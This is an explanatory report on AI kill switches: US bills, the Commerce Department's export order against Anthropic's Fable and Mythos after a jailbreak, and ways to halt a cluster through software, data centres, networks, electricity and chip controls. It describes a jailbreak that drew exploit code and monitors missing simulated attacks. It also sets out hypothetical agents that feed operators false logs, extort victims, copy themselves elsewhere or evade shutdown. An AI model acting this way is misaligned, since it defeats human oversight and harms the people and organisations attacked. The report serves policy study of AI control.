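Finally, Thierer objects to the power itself. He considers a government-mandated kill switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, and he raises First Amendment concerns. People use AI systems to write, research and publish, so an order suspending particular users could interfere with their speech. The sponsors' main protections against this are the proportionality rule and the appeals court, but the court may not rule until long after the interruption has had its effect.

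Computer Weekly quotes another critic, Marlin, who worries that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be "a prize for anyone who wants to steal it", fake an order or demand a ransom. Marlin also complains that nobody has defined who decides or what happens after a false alarm. The House bill does name the person who decides, but it provides no compensation for a mistaken order, so the company and its customers would bear the loss.

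### Where the bills stand

Before Kennedy's attempt, members of both parties had told the Associated Press that no AI bill would advance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes Democratic senator Mark Warner's explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Kennedy told Fox News that there was no appetite among his fellow Republicans.

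H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House from January and have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post there. The bill would still need to pass the Senate and get the signature of President Donald Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

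The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its sponsors also have to settle how far it should override state AI laws. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but a week later she had not released the bill text.

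## What can governments already shut down, and how has that been used on AI?

In June 2026, a month before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US Commerce Department used a private letter to take two of Anthropic's models out of service worldwide. The department relied on export law, which Congress wrote to control what American companies send abroad. Governments have other powers that could affect an AI company, its customers or its electricity supply. Few of these powers could stop a training run, and legislators created most of them for other purposes.

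### The Fable and Mythos directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

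Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The letter came at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the call and less than five after the letter.

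The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. It did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off, and Americans could legally have kept using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date.

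Anthropic's other models kept running, and the order did not mention training. The order could still have slowed work inside the company, because foreign engineers would have needed a licence to access the two models.

### What the government said, and what Anthropic said

Lutnick's letter cited, in general terms, an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

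David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest defence, reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government reluctantly used export controls. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

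A third explanation is that the White House feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but only one source supports it. Anthropic says nobody had raised this with the company (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

Anthropic later tested how much capability the jailbreak exposed. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. This is good evidence that the reported jailbreak was minor, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global's (2026) coverage of the hearing reports no results from that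 evaluation.

Officials still had some reason for caution. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable is the same model behind a filter. On 12 June, that filter had been in public use for only three days. Officials could reasonably have asked for a short pause while both sides checked Amazon's report. The open-ended order is harder to justify, because it stayed in force for more than two weeks of checking.

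### Was using the model an "export"?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, describes the controls as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown explains their two legal grounds in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

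Both grounds assume that a foreigner who uses a model has received an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot user sees only an answer, never the weights or source code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress has been considering a bill that would give the department power to control such use.

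The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review's essay gives a reason to doubt that the reply is enough, which is that the regulations don't treat a program as released merely because somebody could, with great effort, reconstruct its source code. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The worldwide scope is the weakest part of the government's case, because a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia doesn't obviously justify cutting off a Canadian lawyer's access.

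### Who could review the order?

No judge approved the letter, and Kessler said it needed no sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. It could also sue, but Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic would mainly have to argue that the decision was unconstitutional or that officials went beyond the statute.

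The first to sue was a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little time to decide whether they were legal.

Members of Congress could only ask questions, and on 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. The four included Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, sponsors of the rival House bills.

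### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Besides the filter, Anthropic committed to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early government access to its strongest models, staff to work beside government testers, and a significant allocation of computing power for government research. The company presents these as an extension of earlier cooperation,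 and some of them may be good policy. But it negotiated them while its best product was switched off, so the power to stop a model also gave officials influence over how the company used its compute.

The effect spread to a competitor. On the day of the partial restoration, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show officials a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal", a threat that means the scheme is no longer entirely voluntary.

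### Critics and defenders

Most critics accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a model. Anthropic agrees in its statement, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In a U.S. Senate letter of 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal. They also feared that customers would move to Chinese models, which American officials cannot suddenly withdraw. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants Congress to write the rules.

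R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use on any American laboratory whenever somebody finds a flaw. Anthropic similarly objects that all current models can be jailbroken to some degree, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawal would stop nearly every release.

A senior White House official, however, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, or may have been misguided or disproportionate. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

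Kessler has a point that a written rule can be too slow for a new kind of threat. But the department could have acted on 12 June and still published its criteria the following week, so that OpenAI and everyone else would have known what to avoid.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Four months earlier, the Pentagon had wanted more of Anthropic's technology. Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, most of which neither side disputed.

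On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other federal agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that the company was essential to it.

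Anthropic refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. He issued the formal designation on 3 March under section 3252, a law Congress passed to keep adversaries from sabotaging national security systems.

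Hegseth's ban could have had the same effect as shutting down a cluster, although nobody ordered a shutdown. Anthropic uses data centres owned by Amazon, which also sells cloud services to the military. Read literally, the ban would have made Amazon choose between its military contracts and its contract with Anthropic. If Amazon had kept the military contracts, Anthropic would have lost the chips in those data centres for both training and inference. The June directive did not reach nearly as far.

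The government's lawyer told the court that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. In effect, officials feared that a company held a kill switch over the military. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

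Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to ban all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after the two announcements of 27 February. Two days after that memo, its author emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

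The Pentagon can still buy its AI elsewhere. The ruling does not settle a second case, in which Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review a designation made under a different procurement law. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists oral argument for 19 May.

The courts restrained the government here, but the final judgment came six months after Trump's post, while agencies had begun blocking Claude the same day. Anthropic won partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which would not have been available against the June export letter, so a company that thinks an export order is retaliation would have to rely more heavily on the Constitution.

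### Other powers that could reach a cluster

The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. It is better suited to taking over computing power than to switching it off. If the government placed a priority order for all 100,000 chips in the imagined cluster, the training run would have to wait while government work ran. It is unclear whether the Act could also force a developer to remove a model's restrictions, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it that way.

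Emergency powers in American energy law give officials limited help in shutting down an AI cluster. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants and grid companies to generate, deliver or exchange electricity during a shortage. Congress wrote it to maintain the power supply, and it doesn't clearly allow the secretary to disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing. Section 215A, which covers attacks on the grid, lets the secretary issue orders lasting up to 15 days once the president declares a grid security emergency. An AI system that attacked the grid might qualify, but the section refers to a "malicious act", and lawyers could dispute whether software pursuing an unintended goal is malicious. Section 215A wouldn't apply to a model that stole money or copied its own weights, because neither would threaten the grid.

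Texas comes closest to having a physical switch. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers electricity users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025, including large AI data centres. They need arrangements that let the grid operator reduce their supply when it has to cut customers off to prevent a wider blackout. The equipment doesn't distinguish training from inference. But the law lets the operator use it only to deal with an electricity shortage, so it couldn't lawfully cut off a dangerous model when power is plentiful. Even during a shortage, a data centre with its own generators could keep running.

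Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and would usually need to evaluate the model to establish a systemic risk, so the power is poorly suited to an emergency lasting hours. It also governs the European market and wouldn't stop a training run.

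British export law is similar to American law but narrower. Ministers can tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item because of a weapons or military use abroad, and electronic transfers of software and technology count as exports. This power might stop a developer from sending model weights overseas. But Britain has no general equivalent of the American rule that treats sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a British minister would find it harder to repeat what Lutnick did.

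| Power | Who decides | Likely speed | Grounds | Does it reach training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls | Commerce secretary | Hours | Foreign military or security risk | Only indirectly, by barring foreign staff |
| Defense Production Act | President or an agency acting for him | Hours to days | National defence | Yes, if government work takes the chips |
| Federal Power Act | Energy secretary, in some cases after the president declares an emergency | Hours to days | Power shortage or attack on the grid | Doubtful |
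| Texas curtailment rules | Grid operator | Minutes | Too little electricity to meet demand | Yes, unless the site has its own power |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Weeks or months | Breach of the Act or serious systemic risk | No |
| UK export controls | Business secretary | Days or longer | Weapons or military use abroad | No, but could stop weights leaving the country |

### Would a new law add power or confine it?

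The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill written for this purpose, would require a covered incident, consultation with two other officials and a proportionate response, and would send disputes to a federal appeals court. Lutnick did not have to meet any of the first three requirements, and it was uncertain what review Anthropic could get. Compared with what happened in June, the bill looks more like a restraint on the government than critics such as Thierer allow.

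A statute would also fill a gap in export law. The export letter shut down a whole service only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. A developer that verified its users' nationality could obey a similar letter and keep serving every American customer, and after June companies have a strong reason to build that check. Export law would then do little about a model that was dangerous when Americans used it. A statute that covered domestic use would give officials a power they now have only by accident, and one that covered training would give them an almost entirely new power.

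But a new law limits officials only if they can't use other powers to avoid it. The House bill's triggers don't clearly fit the Fable case, so a commerce secretary facing the same facts next year might send the same letter. To prevent that, Congress would have to bar officials from using export controls to withdraw a model from general use, or make any such order expire within days unless a judge extends it. Officials would object that they might need this power in a real emergency, but an exception allowing emergency use for a few days would address most of that concern.

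## How could a large cluster be stopped, and when would that fail?

Whatever law an official uses to order a shutdown, someone still has to stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues, the Brown University team that studied electricity shutdowns, argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and give too little thought to how anyone would carry out the decision.

An official could try to stop a cluster through the developer's software, the data centre, the network, the electricity supply or the chips. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts shutdown methods by level in much the same way. The owner of each level can act narrowly or broadly. A network company can block one address or thousands, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. CSET advises matching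 the method to the incident. Blocking access may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses in six escalating steps. First, the developer or the business using the model has to detect the problem. It then disconnects the system from the network and cancels the passwords and keys that give the system access to other machines. Next, the developer shuts down the model. If that fails, the data-centre operator shuts down the facility. After that, officials compel network companies to cut the facility's connections. Finally, a utility cuts off its electricity, which comes last because it costs the most and is the least precise response. None of the six steps relies on a control inside the chips.

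### The developer's software

The developer usually has the most precise control. In the imagined cluster, where half of the 100,000 chips are training the model that stole passwords, an engineer at the developer cancels the training job in the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. Those chips fall idle within minutes. The engineer then cancels the stolen passwords, and the older model on the other half keeps serving banks and hospitals. To stop the older model, the engineer would set the system that handles requests to reject them, either from everyone or from a single customer.

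One or two people can do all of this, and they can undo it quickly because the weights are still in storage. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI wants to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would be faster but would leave nobody to spot a false alarm.

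These controls are useless if nobody notices the problem. Anthropic tested the monitoring it used for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced, on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so these rates don't show how often the monitor would catch ordinary misbehaviour, but they do show that a developer with a working switch can still not know when to use it.

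A developer that knows about the problem may not want to act. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website for two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. OpenAI did pause some work after the Hugging Face breach, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim, but the pauses mostly affected training and tests rather than products already on sale.

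The developer may also have no control over the machines. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't stop the agent, because its licence gives it no operational control over the agent or the hardware.

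In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. State officials could also order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Requiring a demonstration is sensible because a company that has never tried its switch may find that it doesn't work. But the demonstration would test only the developer's own controls, which would no longer work on the adapted agent in the Brown example once the firm installed it elsewhere.

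### The data-centre operator

The data center's operator can stop the machines without the developer's help. It looks up which machines the developer is using and switches them off remotely or sends a technician to cut the power to the racks. A supervisor and a few technicians may be enough. In the imagined cluster, the cloud company could shut down only the training half if its records showed which machines belonged to which job. Otherwise it would have to shut down both halves.

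A sudden shutdown destroys any training done since the developer last saved the weights, and restarting tens of thousands of chips can take hours or longer. In a colocation data centre, tenants own their machines and the landlord supplies space, power and cooling. The landlord can cut off a tenant's power but usually can't tell what the tenant is running.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe controls at the data centre as highly ready, meaning that there is no technological hurdle to implementing them. Besides kill switches for chips, they suggest limiting the connections between chips and classifying the work the machines are doing by measurements taken from outside them.

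Slowing the links between groups of chips would cripple a training run but leave most inference working, so it could be a more selective control than a power switch. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas one copy of a finished model runs on a small group. Someone would have to install and test the control before an emergency, and the developer would have to accept it in a cluster it had paid to make as fast as possible.

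Colgan and colleagues warn that the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome an operator's refusal, but getting one takes time.

### Network connections

Disconnecting a cluster from the internet contains a system but does not stop it. In the imagined case, technicians would close the data centre's outside connections, which would stop the copying of files within seconds. The training run could carry on, because its chips communicate over cables inside the building and the training data is probably stored there too. The banks and hospitals would lose the older model at once. Disconnection is therefore a good first response to a model that is stealing files, but a poor way to stop training. Technicians can reverse it in minutes by reopening the connections.

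If the company agrees to disconnect a cluster from the internet, a handful of its staff can do it. An official who has to compel the disconnection has a much bigger task, because a large data centre may connect through several companies. Colgan and colleagues list transit providers (which carry traffic between networks), internet exchanges (where networks meet) and the colocation operator. Missing one connection can leave the system online. Colgan and colleagues judge the legal powers for this step to be ill-suited, untested or both.

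### Electricity

An official with the legal authority could instruct the utility to cut power to the site, and the utility's control room would open the circuit breakers on the lines that serve it. But large data centres have their own backup power, so batteries would keep the machines running while generators started. Unless somebody also shut down the generators, the cluster could keep running until they ran out of fuel.

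In July 2026, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centres. The data centres' own control systems detected the disturbance and quickly moved more than 3 gigawatts of demand to backup power. The local utility, Dominion Energy, said it had disconnected nobody, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (2026). The data centres used backup power only briefly, but two years earlier, 60 data centres with a combined demand of 1.5 gigawatts had run on their generators for several hours, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026).

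The July event also shows that a sudden cut can disturb the grid. The lost demand was about 3 per cent of the load on PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., and lights flickered as far away as Chicago, Boston and Miami. The New Carlisle data centre alone could account for about a third of that amount. A grid operator would therefore want some warning before several large sites shut down at the same time. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects rules soon that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. Such rules would protect the grid without removing the data centres' generators.

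During a heatwave that month, the Energy Department had already told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators, as Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. Its emergency orders allowed temporary power cuts to electricity users of 50 megawatts or more that had backup generation, according to The Energy News Beat's *Largest US power grid PJM escalates emergency actions to avoid blackouts* (2026). These orders show that the department can get data centres off the grid in a shortage. But the department wanted to free up electricity for everyone else, which it could do without stopping any computing.

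Some data centres will depend on the grid even less in future. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. A utility can't cut power to a site that makes all its own electricity, so officials would have to stop the turbines or their gas supply. But backup power may be less of an obstacle at a site used only for training. A developer can resume training from saved weights after an outage, so it has less reason to pay for enough generators to keep the whole cluster running.

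Officials would also need legal authority, which American energy law doesn't clearly give them. They might eventually get a court order, but by then an agent might have copied itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), an account of the Brown paper. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts if private firms won't act, and that the grid is at best "a weak backstop".

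### Controls inside the chips

A control inside the chip avoids some of these problems because it stops the chip no matter where its electricity comes from. The main proposals are remote disabling, location checks and expiring permissions.

A chip with remote disabling would contain a small secure processor that accepted only commands with the right cryptographic signature. To stop a cluster, the authority would list the chips' serial numbers, sign a command and send it over the network. Each chip would check the signature and shut down. The authority could stop one chip or every chip of a certain type, and a second signed command could restart them. Whoever held the signing key could issue these commands alone unless the designers required several keys. Because the command has to reach the chip, this method would be harder to use if officials had already disconnected the cluster from the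 internet.

A location check could tell an official roughly where a chip is, but it can't stop the chip from running. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal took at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Network congestion can make a chip look further away than it is, but not closer. The check could show that a chip is still in the eastern United States and not in Asia. It couldn't show which building the chip is in or what it is doing.

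A chip with an expiring licence would stop unless the authority kept renewing the licence. Suppose the imagined cluster uses 24-hour licences, and each chip requests a new one six hours before the old one expires.

| Time | What the authority does | What happens at the cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 8 a.m. | Renews all 100,000 licences | Each chip checks the signature and records the new expiry time |
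| Monday, 10 p.m. | Has heard nothing yet | An alarm shows that the model in training is copying files |
| Midnight | Learns of the alarm and decides not to renew the 50,000 training chips | Training continues, because the licences are still valid |
| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | Renews the inference chips and refuses the others | The developer learns of the refusal and can save the weights or object |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Does nothing | The licences lapse and the training chips stop, while the older model keeps running |
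| Wednesday, noon | Accepts that the danger has passed and issues new licences | The developer restarts training from the last saved weights |

The training run stops ten hours after the alarm, and the files have probably left the cluster long before then. The licence would therefore need a quicker response alongside it, such as disconnecting the network. Its advantage is that the chips stop even if the developer refuses to cooperate and no message can reach the chips.

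The 28-hour halt is a modest cost for stopping a dangerous model. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 50,000 chips idle for that long costs the developer $2.8 million, plus the cost of repeating any work it hadn't saved.

The example also assumes that the authority knows which chips are doing the training. A licence belongs to a chip, not a job, so a company could move the training run to the chips that still have licences. To prevent that, the authority would have to refuse licences for all 100,000 chips, which would cut off the hospitals, or inspect what each half of the cluster was doing.

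Most of this technology isn't ready. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness rating to using chip hardware to track chips or restrict what people do with them, meaning that there is no working prototype and important details are undecided. Axios reported in September 2026 that versions of the licence technology exist, but that the Center for a New American Security, which proposed the licences, thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a working version. Chips routinely check digital signatures, but it is far harder to build a control that an owner can't remove after years of physical access.

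Even a perfect design would not cover chips that companies have already bought. Their owners could install restrictions as software, but Barnett and colleagues say that software controls may be easier to subvert than other methods. Simpler measures are available sooner. The same researchers give their highest rating to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors and to inspecting data centres. These measures would at least let officials know where the hardware is.

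The table compares the five ways of stopping a cluster.

| Method | Who has to act | Narrowest target | How fast it can be reversed | Does it exist today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's software | The developer's staff | One request or job | Minutes | Yes |
| Data centre | The cloud company or landlord | One machine or customer | Hours or longer | Yes |
| Network | The company, or every provider that connects it | One address | Minutes | Yes, but officials' power to compel it is untested |
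| Electricity | The utility and whoever controls the generators | Usually a whole site | Hours or longer | Yes, but without a fast legal route in the United States |
| Chips | Whoever holds the signing keys | One chip | As soon as the authority allows it | Mostly proposed |

### Stopping a finished model is harder than stopping training

All these methods are easiest to use on a frontier training run. The run needs a huge cluster, which takes years to build, can't be moved, and usually has a known owner. Stopping the run leaves the model unfinished, although any weights saved so far would still need protection.

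If each copy of a finished model takes 50 chips, the hardware in the imagined cluster could run 2,000 copies, each in a different building. Colgan and colleagues likewise point out that real data centres able to run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to train it.

Officials would first have to find the copies, and in July Hugging Face couldn't tell where the attack on it was coming from. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue system through its internet address. They think a system confined to a few data centres would be relatively straightforward to shut down, but one running on many personal computers or a network of hijacked machines might be effectively impossible to track down. Their last-resort ideas for that case include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. They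 don't know whether either would work, and both would do enormous damage to everybody nearby.

It would be better to stop the system from spreading in the first place. Barnett and colleagues propose strong identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent hardware or earn money. These checks don't require a kill switch, and they would also help against human criminals.

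Post-training, in which a developer trains a finished model further to change its behaviour or improve its skills, can take much less compute than the original run. A developer might therefore make an existing model more dangerous on a cluster too small to attract attention. Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training, inference and post-training as separate tasks for this reason. A rule that only stops new training runs comes too late if a dangerous model already exists.

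A model is almost impossible to withdraw once its weights are public, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it elsewhere. Researchers have proposed models that would run only on specific hardware, but Barnett and colleagues rate this approach as far from ready. Until it is ready, a government's main option is to restrict the release of dangerous weights.

Developers may also make training harder to stop by spreading it over many sites. Suppose the imagined developer trains its model at ten sites with 10,000 chips each. An official who closes one site removes a tenth of the chips, and the developer can restart from its saved weights on the other nine. To end the run by force, the official would have to close most of the sites at about the same time. The drawback for the developer is that chips in different cities exchange results more slowly than chips in the same building. Spreading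 out mainly weakens methods that work one building at a time. It doesn't protect a law-abiding company from a shutdown order, since a single order to the developer covers all ten sites.

Better algorithms will have a similar effect. If they halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years and about 3,100 in five. The government would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would cover more companies and universities that had nothing to do with the original danger. Some of the plans that Barnett and colleagues examine would therefore also ban certain research into better algorithms. They hope that controls could exempt personal computers, but they accept that this may not be possible if dangerous AI comes to need very little compute. Few people who support emergency shutdowns of giant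 data centres would support that much control over ordinary computers.

An American official can't order a foreign data centre to close. Colgan and colleagues give this as one reason cutting the power might fail, since an agent could already be using computers in another country.

### Does a kill switch work worst when it matters most?

These limits suggest that a kill switch works best on law-abiding domestic companies and worst in the gravest emergencies. If so, governments would gain a dangerous new power that provides very little protection.

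A law-abiding developer has the most precise controls over its cluster and will use them when an official orders it to, so the government doesn't need any other method in that case. A domestic company that refuses can still be stopped, because it can't hide a site that uses as much electricity as a city, and it often rents the machines from a cloud company that doesn't want to defy the government. Stopping it would take longer and probably involve a court, which may be acceptable if the danger is weeks away. A switch is much less useful against a foreign company or a criminal with a copy of the weights.

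Whether cutting the power would work in the gravest emergencies depends on what has gone wrong. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might need to do it: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These aren't independent, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise shut it down. It might also re-establish itself on other machines faster than anyone could issue an order, and Colgan and colleagues admit that cutting the power is unlikely to work in that case.

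Paul Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In lectures, he argues that an out-of-control group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and that shutting the models down would be harder than it sounds (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If he is right about what these systems could do, a government that waited for the attack to begin might find that none of its switches worked.

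But a very dangerous system can still be easy to stop. If a model with catastrophic abilities is still training on a single cluster, one engineer could halt it with a few commands. Six months later, with copies in a hundred places, the same model might be impossible to shut down. The chance of stopping it depends mostly on how early somebody recognises the danger and how far the system has spread by then. The objection is therefore much stronger against a switch that officials plan to use only after an AI system has begun doing serious harm than against one they could use on a training run at the first clear warning. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly leaves out the power to act that early.

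The legal obstacles also matter least in the worst cases. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials and companies might quickly disregard them in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They argue instead for a power cut when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and nobody has managed to stop the software. A clear law and a rehearsed procedure could then save days, although officials would still have to deal with the backup generators.

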